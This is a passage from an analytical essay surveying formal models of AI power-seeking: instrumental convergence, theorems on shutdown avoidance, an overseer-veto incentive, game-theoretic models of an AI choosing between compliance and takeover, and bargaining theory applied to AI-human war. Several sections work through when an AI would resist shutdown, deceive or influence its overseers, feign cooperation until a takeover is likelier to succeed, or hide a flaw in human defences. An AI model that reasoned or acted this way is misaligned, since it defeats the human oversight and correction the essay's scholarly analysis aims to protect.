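Miller and colleagues describe a case in which even a far-sighted agent might change its goal. An AI promises to reward a person, Alice, if she treats it well. Alice doesn't believe the promise, because once she has treated the AI well, it no longer benefits from rewarding her. If the AI visibly rewrote its utility function so that it strongly disvalued breaking promises, Alice would trust it, and it would do better even by its original utility function. This works only if others can observe the change and the AI cares how they treat it. An AI far stronger than everyone else wouldn't need their trust, so humans couldn't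 count on it to change its goal in this way when they had little leverage.

### Satiable goals and attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources and can exchange them for a gamble that yields 1,000 units with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If its goal is insatiable and each extra unit is worth as much as the last, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it accepts. If its utility stops rising at 10 units, winning is worth only 10, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and it refuses.

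Many goals fall between these extremes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to have a utility of roughly 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. This utility keeps rising with wealth but never exceeds 1.

| Agent's utility | Keep 10 units | Take the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | Accept |
| Stops rising at 10 | 10 | 1 | Refuse |
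| 1 − e^(−αw), α = 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.100 | Accept |
| 1 − e^(−αw), α = 0.02 | 0.181 | 0.100 | Refuse |

The size of the prize hardly matters to the agents in the last two rows. Even a prize of a trillion units would give the gamble an expected utility of only about 0.1.

The agent's choice also depends on what it already has. If the agent in the second row had only half a unit, keeping it would be worth 0.5 and the gamble would still be worth 1, so it would accept. A satiable goal therefore protects humans only if the agent can get enough of what it wants without taking risks. The prospect of later earnings can also make a linear agent cautious. If it expects to earn another 200 units later, provided it doesn't run out now, keeping its 10 units is worth 210 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × 1,200 = 120, so it refuses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies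 this kind of situation and finds that the threat of running out can change how much risk an agent takes.

An agent can want only a limited amount of something and still always want to be more certain that it has it. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* replies that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip would make a takeover less appealing. Suppose that the AI is 99.9% sure it has made a paperclip, that a successful takeover would make it completely sure, and that a failed one would get the paperclip destroyed. It would then attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure were below 0.1%.

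Forethought wants to pay misaligned AI systems not to rebel, relying on their risk aversion. Consider an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, which gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. If its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars, about $394 (roughly 10 cents a day) is enough, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their word.

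No payment would work if the AI thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay, so the scheme suits AI systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful. An AI that is too risk-averse might also prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. If it cared about human welfare, it might even drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse.

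A further difficulty is that developers can offer an AI only small gambles during training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to astronomically high stakes. A commenter on the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it somewhat implausible that this caution would carry over in a badly misaligned AI.

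### One agent or many copies?

Developers can run many copies of an AI at once, all with the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Carlsmith suggests counting each copy as a separate AI. If the copies all want the world to contain more paperclips, they share a goal, and a model can often treat them as one agent. But each copy might instead want power for itself. If a takeover needed many such copies, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and humans could make this harder by monitoring their communications. Buying the cooperation of selfish copies would also be more expensive. Forethought points out that each would need a payment, whereas paying one copy is enough if the copies care about each other's income as much as their own.

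Copies can also take risks together that none would take alone. Suppose each of 100 copies has 10 units, and its utility equals the number of units it has, up to a maximum of 50. Each can stake its 10 units on a 10% chance of winning 1,000. A copy on its own refuses, because its expected utility would fall from 10 to 0.1 × 50 = 5. But if all 100 gamble independently and share the winnings equally, five wins are enough to give every copy 50 units. On average ten copies win, and the chance of fewer than five wins is only about 2%. Each copy's expected utility is then about 49.7, so they all accept. This works only if the gambles are independent, and in a joint takeover attempt the copies would probably succeed or fail together, so sharing the gains would do little to reduce the risk.

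## Deriving power-seeking when the goals are unknown

A modeller who doesn't know what an agent wants can still ask what nearly any goal would lead it to do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot built to play chess. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) recounts his prediction that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these behaviours in, because the robot can't win games while it is off and wins more of them with more computing power.

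Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the general thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals, because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's examples were survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

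Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this statement combines the claim that power would help with most goals with the claim that most agents will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Formal models derive the second claim from the first by assuming that the agent maximises a single utility or reward function. That function can include a dislike of robbery, so the dispute becomes about which functions an agent is likely to have.

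*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early formal model. As the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent allocates resources among them, which generates new resources. The main result is that an agent indifferent to what happens in a region will take the region's resources unless doing so uses more than it yields. Suppose a valley holds 10 units of timber and ore, and extracting them uses 3. The agent gains 7 units for what it does care about, so it strips the valley, even though it has nothing against the people who live there. If they could make extraction use 12 units, the agent would leave them alone.

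This model predicts expulsion without hostility, but it assumes that the agent is completely indifferent to the valley and has a use for 7 more units. Tarsney adds that a result based on such specific rules about how regions work can only weakly support a claim about a wide range of situations.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a more general setting called a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves the world to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a reward to each state, and the agent tries to maximise its discounted total reward. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy does better. Turner and colleagues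 leave the reward function unspecified and ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can no longer influence. E means the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per period. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in whichever it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. POWER measures power *to* do things, in Bales's sense, rather than power over anyone.

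The definition of POWER does not imply that agents will seek it. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one route has a POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet the route with the higher POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. POWER is an average over goals, so a route can score higher because it is much better for a few goals, even if another route is better for most.

Their theorem therefore needs an extra symmetry condition. One region of the world "contains a copy" of another if you can pair up their states so that everything the agent could do in the smaller region matches something it could do in the larger one. If a reward function makes the smaller region the better choice, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes the larger region the better choice. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, those that favour the smaller region can't outnumber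 those that favour the larger. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions.

An exact copy is hard to find in a messy world. The condition is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then the only states that matter are those where it ends up.

Suppose such an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on, which lets it reach any of three other final states and stay there. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The probability that the agent must carry on to reach the best state is therefore 3/4. Counting permutations gives the same answer, because shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign four different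 rewards to the four states.

The same reasoning applies to any single state, not just shutdown. A robot that maximises its average reward will usually not stay forever on one particular spot in a room, because some other spot will usually be better. But it may well cross that spot on the way. It can't pass through shutdown, so it has to avoid it if it would rather end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even though most look nothing like the game's scoring system.

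These results concern perfect planners, but an agent's power also depends on what it knows. In another of their examples, turning left leads to two final states that are easy to find. Turning right leads to three, but the agent can reach two of those only by picking the one right action out of an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, a perfect planner has more power on the right (3/4 against 2/3), while an agent that has found only the easy routes has more on the left (2/3 against 1/2). So the action that seeks power may differ between a weak system and a strong one.

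Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they caution that none of this proves that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What counts as one outcome?

In the toy case, shutdown was a single state. But a machine that is off might be in any of ten storage bays, and a modeller could describe each as a separate state. If the rewards for all thirteen states are now drawn independently, the chance that the best state lies on the second branch falls from 3/4 to 3/13, even though the machine, its options and its abilities are the same.

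| Shutdown states | Other final states | Chance that the best state is not shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 = 75% |
| 10 | 3 | 3/13 ≈ 23% |
| 10 | 30 | 30/40 = 75% |
| 1 | 30 | 30/31 ≈ 97% |

The answer depends on whether the agent cares which bay it is in. If it doesn't, all ten bays have the same reward, so they amount to one draw and the answer goes back to 3/4. It is reasonable to think that no sensible agent would care, but that is an assumption about which differences the agent's goal responds to. The method was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

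Thorstad turns this into a dilemma by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' own theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this result means there is an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same, but that reply gives up counting states, which the argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on.

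I think a defender's best response is that a running agent can usually make more of the differences *that goals tend to be about* than an idle one can.

A switched-off machine can't build a factory, cure a disease or solve an equation. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what goals are like, and no percentage follows from it. The theorem is correct for any given description of the world, but it doesn't determine which description a modeller should use.

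### From shuffled goals to trained ones

Counting also gives every shuffle of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values favour some crime, the same proportion that favoured avoiding shutdown in the toy case. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

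Training rules out many goals but leaves others open, so a trained agent's goals are not chosen at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only "training-compatible" goals, those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They then place the agent in an unfamiliar situation where one action is certain to lead to shutdown and the others are not. Because the states in this situation never came up in training, training-compatible goals can assign them different rewards.

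Suppose a goal compatible with the training makes shutdown the agent's best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to produces a new goal. This goal fits the training just as well, since both states lie outside it. But a sufficiently patient agent with the new goal will avoid shutdown, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. If there are many such states to swap with, each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown corresponds to many that lead it to avoid shutdown.

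This partly answers Thorstad, because it no longer assumes that a trained agent could have any goal at all. However, the goals that fit an agent's training are not all equally likely to result from it. Someone raised to help old ladies in one town will probably help them in the next, although "help them only in this town" fits the upbringing equally well. The argument also represents shutdown as a single state, so the problem of description remains. As Clark notes, the result is analytic, not experimental, and assumes that the agent acquires some goal consistent with its training. It still shows that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out later resistance to shutdown.

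Other work relaxes the assumption of perfect planning. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that a broad class of decision-makers also tend to move towards states with more options. Someone can redirect these decision-makers from one goal to another by changing a parameter, and some of them don't maximise anything. But Turner has warned that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these theorems to real systems.

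### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney drops the reward signal altogether. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes, and it maximises the expected utility of those outcomes. To represent ignorance of its goals, Tarsney gives it a random utility function. The method for generating this function must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utilities, and it must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. Suppose that this random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Convergence on power can then have three strengths:

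- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- Absolute: it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

Which of these kinds of convergence holds depends on what "more powerful" means. If one position lets the agent do everything the other does and something else, convergence is strict but not absolute, because some agents have no use for the extra option. Convergence is absolute if the more powerful position improves on the other in every direction, as extra money might if it raised the agent's chance of success at any goal. If the more powerful position only offers a wider range of *different* outcomes, some agents will prefer the narrower range, so convergence is at most strict.

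Most real choices involve trade-offs, and the method often gives no answer for these. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

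An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it makes one of the good ones more likely. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, so it gets 1/3 from ruling out one of the others and 1/2 from making its favourite more likely. The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

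This difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so both agents would want it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world more like the present one, where many parties hold power and even the strongest can't hope to control everything. Near-absolute power may still not be worth seeking if the agent is already content or the attempt is too dangerous.

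Bales's point that one side's power need not come at another's expense holds even for absolute power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different things and wouldn't give way.

J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also considers an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds that they bias the agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. According to Clark, the biases are towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival.

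Tarsney, by contrast, counts survival as a convergent goal, on the assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and so produce the same results as if it had been destroyed. Survival then allows every outcome that destruction does, and more. Tarsney calls this assumption an idealisation, and it fails if the agent's mere existence changes the outcome, for example because people behave differently while the machine is running. The simple argument for survival depends on this assumption, whereas the bias towards keeping options open appears in both accounts.

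### From seeking power to dominating humans

An agent can want more options without wanting to rule anyone. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly any try to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

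The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power to this degree. Thorstad replies that these two claims use different standards of misalignment. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, and developers may well build something like it, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if developers deploy agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that want something else enough to outweigh it.

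Supporters point to systems that learn the wrong lesson from training. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore chests. Thorstad thinks such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of what the argument needs. He cites an exchange in which he asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction better than a crude maximiser would, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do when it had the power to act, since an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

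Thorstad argues that the theorems don't fill the gap because they concern the wrong premise. If an agent would resist shutdown, that helps explain why people couldn't stop it once it was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. It might equally want to keep running so that it could help humanity or save the whales. Keeping options open doesn't clearly require taking control of people either. Gallow points out that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents for it to interact with.

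Thorstad's criticism is that these arguments fail to establish the strong claim, which is different from showing it to be false.

### An incentive without a distribution over goals

Some arguments avoid the problem of choosing a distribution by treating each goal separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of these actions, so it leaves out the inhibitions that stop Carlsmith's employee from stealing.

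Clark makes a similar argument about the human power to override an agent, which he calls a veto. Let X be how much of its goal the agent would expect to achieve if nobody intervened, v the chance that humans do intervene, and L the average loss to the goal when they do. The agent expects to achieve X − vL. If X is 100 and L is 80, a 5% chance of intervention leaves it with 96, and a 1% chance leaves it with 99.2. The agent does better if humans are less likely to intervene, whatever its goal is.

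The conclusion depends on L being positive. Clark assumes that the goal takes time, that the agent must keep running to achieve it, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. If the agent expected its overseers to catch mistakes and improve its results by 20 units on average, L would be −20. A 5% chance of intervention would then raise its expected achievement to 101, and it would want more oversight. The comparison also assumes that the resources humans supply stay the same. An agent that depends on human power stations might lose more by removing humans than it gained.

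Clark says an agent can respond to the veto by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers, or removing them. Suppose the agent faces a 5% chance of an intervention that would make it lose 80 units, an expected loss of 4. An influence campaign has a 50% chance of reducing that expected loss by 2, but it uses 0.2 units and has a 5% chance of provoking the intervention. Its net value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 − 0.05 × (80 − 4) = −3, so the agent complies. If the chance of provoking the intervention were 0.5%, the agent would have the same incentive to avoid intervention, but the campaign's net value would be 0.42, so it would try to influence its overseers.

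This approach also suggests how a benevolent agent might subjugate people. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion humans, and 800 of them can switch it off. Removing humanity would defeat the goal. But even if deceiving the 800 overseers destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in ten million, so the agent would deceive them if avoiding interference raised the total by slightly more than that. Everyone else could live well, but nobody would ever use the off switch.

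The argument fails if the goal forbids such deception outright, if the goal counts everyone's loss of control as a loss of welfare, or if the agent values correction. Clark concedes that every developed philosophical account on which the autonomy of the governed matters meets at least one of the first two conditions. He worries that training may produce a cruder goal, based on whichever aspects of welfare can be measured by developers.

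Clark also tested whether language models could work out the basic argument. Eight models from different developers received the premises without any of the paper's vocabulary, and six of them derived the full argument in most of their answers. An AI model scored the answers. The test shows only that such systems can produce this reasoning, not that any of them has the goal of avoiding oversight.

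Gallow's objection about random desires doesn't apply to Clark's result, because Clark never draws a goal at random. But the result doesn't show how large the incentive to seek power is. Clark accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", and that for a well-behaved agent, whose overseers have little reason to intervene, the incentive may be too small to justify any action with a downside. Predicting whether an agent would act on the incentive requires numbers for its patience, its chance of being shut down and what it would lose by resisting.

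## Modelling the choice between compliance and conflict

Saklakov's model combines these quantities. In it, an agent either stays under human control or seizes control. The agent earns a reward r for each step it keeps running, and p is again the chance per step that humans switch it off permanently. Seizing control ends that risk but causes a one-off loss C, covering the resources the agent uses up and any damage it suffers.

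### One agent and an off switch

With a discount factor γ, staying under human control is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Confronting humans is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ), because the agent earns nothing in the step when it confronts and r in every later one. If r is 1, the two values are equal when the cost is

C\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The agent gains by confronting if C is below C\* and loses if C is above it. C\* is measured in steps of reward, so a C\* of 10 means the agent would sacrifice up to ten steps of reward to get rid of the off switch.

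| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of staying | Value of a free takeover | Break-even cost C\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 9 | −0.17 |

The agent in the last row would refuse a takeover even if it cost nothing. It would lose one step's reward for certain, and it doesn't care enough about the future for a 1% risk of shutdown to outweigh that loss. This result depends on the assumption that the agent earns no reward while it confronts humans. If it kept earning, every value of C\* would rise by 1. The patient agent's would go from 48.75 to 49.75, which hardly matters, but the last agent's would go from −0.17 to 0.83, so it would accept a takeover that cost less than 0.83.

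Under Saklakov's timing, a free takeover is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% shutdown risk. Saklakov also claims, citing Turner and colleagues, that for almost all reward functions a misaligned agent eventually has a positive incentive to take over. The agent in the last row of the table is a counterexample from the model itself, because its reward is ordinary and it still prefers to stay.

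The model gives the agent the same reward before and after a takeover, so the agent's only reason to take over is to avoid shutdown. If control of the world's resources doubled its reward, a free takeover would be worth 198 to the patient agent. If the agent depended on human engineers and power stations, and losing them halved its reward, a free takeover would be worth 49.5, slightly less than continuing to comply.

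Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one for which C is enormous, because harming or disobeying humans is itself a loss to it. This definition guarantees that an aligned agent never confronts anyone, but it leaves open how developers could produce one.

### A takeover that might fail

Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that after a failure humans switch the agent off permanently. Confronting is then worth −C + qγ/(1 − γ). For the patient agent facing a 1% shutdown risk, the break-even cost becomes 99q − 50.25:

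| Chance of success | Break-even cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48.75 |
| 90% | 38.85 |
| 70% | 19.05 |
| 50% | −0.75 |

Even if attempting a takeover subtracts nothing from the agent's payoff, the agent needs a slightly better than even chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the attempt subtracts 10, the agent needs a chance of about 61%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the shutdown risk and the discount factor. If humans cut the shutdown risk to 0.1% per step, the agent needs a 92% chance of success before it will attempt a takeover, even if the attempt itself carries no penalty, because it has much more to lose. If the risk stays at 1% but the discount factor rises to 0.999, a chance of just over 9% is enough. The agent then gives more weight to the distant future, and over that longer period it is almost certain to be switched off if it complies, so it has little to lose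 by attempting a takeover.

Humans could therefore make an agent less likely to rebel by rarely switching it off, but they want to be able to switch it off if something goes wrong. Saklakov suggests jointly monitored off switches, which might reduce the risk of needless shutdowns if everyone trusted that nobody would misuse AI.

Saklakov also argues that the agent will confront humans immediately or never, because waiting exposes it to shutdown and brings no benefit. This assumes that the agent's losses from confrontation and its chance of success stay the same, but its chance of success may well improve. Suppose it is 50% now and 90% at the next step, and the agent loses 10 units of value by attempting a takeover. Confronting now is worth 39.5 and never confronting is worth 50.25, but waiting one step and then confronting is worth about 78.5. The agent therefore cooperates now and attacks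 at the next step, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will do once it is stronger.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the expected utilities of successful and failed aggression. If these are K, S and F, the agent attacks when its chance of success is above (K − F)/(S − F). For example, if cooperation is worth 20, success 100 and failure 0, the threshold is 20%. It rises to 90% if humans can make cooperation worth 90.

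Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, so that K is already close to S. Humans could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between cooperation and successful aggression for systems that might threaten them. The second proposal, like Forethought's payments to AI systems that don't rebel, works only if the agent expects humans to keep their word.

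### When humans can strike first

In the model so far, humans only switch the agent off at random. Saklakov also considers a game in which humans choose either to trust the agent or to pre-empt it by trying to shut it down before it can act. The agent chooses either to cooperate or to fight.

Saklakov describes most payoffs only in words, such as "high" and "very low". The table below uses numbers, with the humans' payoff first. When humans are trusting, the agent's payoffs are the same as those of the patient agent above, assuming a takeover is certain to succeed and costs 10. The other payoffs are invented.

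| | Agent cooperates | Agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 50 | −100, 89 |
| Humans pre-empt | 2, 0 | −20, −10 |

Peace isn't an equilibrium here. If humans trust the agent, it does better by fighting (89 against 50). If humans expect a fight, they do better by pre-empting (−20 against −100). Saklakov's theorem generalises this result. Peace can be an equilibrium only if the agent would do worse by confronting trusting humans.

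Mutual attack isn't an equilibrium in this table either, although Saklakov expects it when peace fails. An agent that is sure humans will pre-empt does better by not fighting (0 against −10), and humans who are sure it won't fight do better by trusting it (10 against 2). In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. Humans pre-empt about 80% of the time and the agent fights about 9% of the time, so both hold back less than one time in five. If resisting a shutdown gave the agent some chance of survival, so that its payoff when both sides attack was 5 instead of −10, it would fight whatever humans did, and both sides would attack as Saklakov predicts.

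Now suppose that a takeover reduces the agent's payoff by 60, so that fighting trusting humans is worth only 39 to it. Trust and cooperation are now an equilibrium, but mutual attack may be one too, since each side might still do better by attacking if it expects the other to attack.

Saklakov's theorem is slightly too strong. When fighting and cooperating are worth exactly the same to the agent, trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium, although Saklakov says peace can't be one. The agent wouldn't gain by switching to fighting, and humans wouldn't gain by pre-empting a cooperative agent. This equilibrium is fragile, because the agent has no positive reason to keep cooperating.

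In practice humans would have to estimate the agent's payoffs. With the numbers in the table, they do better by pre-empting whenever they think the agent is more than about 9% likely to fight. So they might shut down a harmless agent that couldn't prove it was harmless. Saklakov warns that such proof may be hard to get, because checking an agent's incentives means working out the value of its best plans. For agents that see only part of their environment, the time this takes can grow exponentially in the worst case. But this doesn't show that checking any particular agent would be hard, since real planning problems often have structure that makes them easier.

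The meaning of "trust" in this game is also a problem. If humans who trusted the agent never switched it off, p would be 0. Staying would then be worth 100 to the agent and a free takeover only 99, so it wouldn't fight. Saklakov instead keeps the agent's incentive fixed whatever humans choose. One could defend this by arguing that humans who trust an agent today can change their minds tomorrow, whatever they promise. On that reading, the conflict comes partly from humans' inability to commit themselves, not only from the agent's goals.

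### Why a peaceful split usually exists

Saklakov's model doesn't let humans offer the agent anything, but an offer could change the agent's choice. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 70% chance of success and lowers the agent's payoff by 10. Attempting it is worth 59.3 to the patient agent and complying is worth 50.25, so the agent rebels. If humans raised its reward from 1 to 1.2 per step, complying would be worth 60.3 and the agent would comply. Cutting the shutdown risk from 1% to 0.69% would also be enough.

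The political scientist James Fearon made a more general version of this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, and both know this beforehand. They could instead divide what is in dispute according to each side's chance of winning, and keep what the war would have destroyed. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal they both preferred to fighting, not only that one side might benefit from the war.

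Suppose humans and an agent are dividing resources worth 1, and the winner of a war would take everything. The agent would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the agent and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to humans. Any split that gives the agent between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

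Fearon's result requires that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon finds the second assumption plausible for political leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power. That assumption is less safe for an artificial agent. Suppose the agent's project is useless unless it gets at least 0.8 of the resources, and humans would never give up more than 0.7. No fixed split would satisfy both sides, but they could still avoid war by holding a lottery that gave the agent a 60% chance of everything, provided the loser honoured the result. Some Mafia bosses have used lotteries in a similar way to share out construction contracts.

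The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's theory to artificial agents that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. The cost of war in this version is a fraction of the resources. If each side has a 50% chance and war would destroy 20%, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's printed formula for the upper limit would give 0.4 here, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

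Goldstein leaves out agents much stronger than humans because bargaining matters little when one side can win while losing almost nothing, as when people step on an anthill. In Fearon's version of the model, an agent with a 99% chance of victory that would lose 1% of the resources' value by fighting would demand at least 98% of them. A peaceful split would still be possible, but humans would get at most 2%.

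Goldstein nevertheless thinks there is a significant chance of war, because the conditions that usually let enemies strike a bargain may be missing. His argument includes no probability estimate.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the agent still puts its chance of victory at 0.6, but humans put their own at 0.7. The agent won't accept less than 0.5 and humans won't accept less than 0.6, so no division of the resources satisfies both. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of war, a threshold of 1.2 here. If humans instead put their chance at 0.5, the estimates add up to 1.1, and both sides would accept a division that gives the agent between 0.5 and 0.6.

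Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and AI would be hard to predict. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a probability of military victory. The weapons might be digital and untried, the two sides would have very different weaknesses, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The AI would also make decisions far faster than humans, and might act unexpectedly in conditions where people hadn't tested it.

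But two sides can agree on the odds of something they both find hard to predict, such as a coin toss. Goldstein accepts this but gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI might analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many humans might also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain. In the example above, such people would demand 0.9 and offer the agent 0.1, when it could expect 0.5 from fighting.

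Fearon argues that, on a strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires private information and a reason not to share it. His main example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's estimate was more accurate because it had better intelligence and a clearer idea of how much its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

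An agent that had found a flaw in the software behind human defences would be in a similar position. If it described the flaw, humans would fix it. If it said only that it knew of one, they might think it was bluffing. It might then attack even though both sides would have preferred a deal based on its true strength.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurements of military capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse data as humans do. These would reduce honest mistakes, but they would do less about bluffing unless humans could learn the agent's strength without its cooperation.

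### Promises that do not bind

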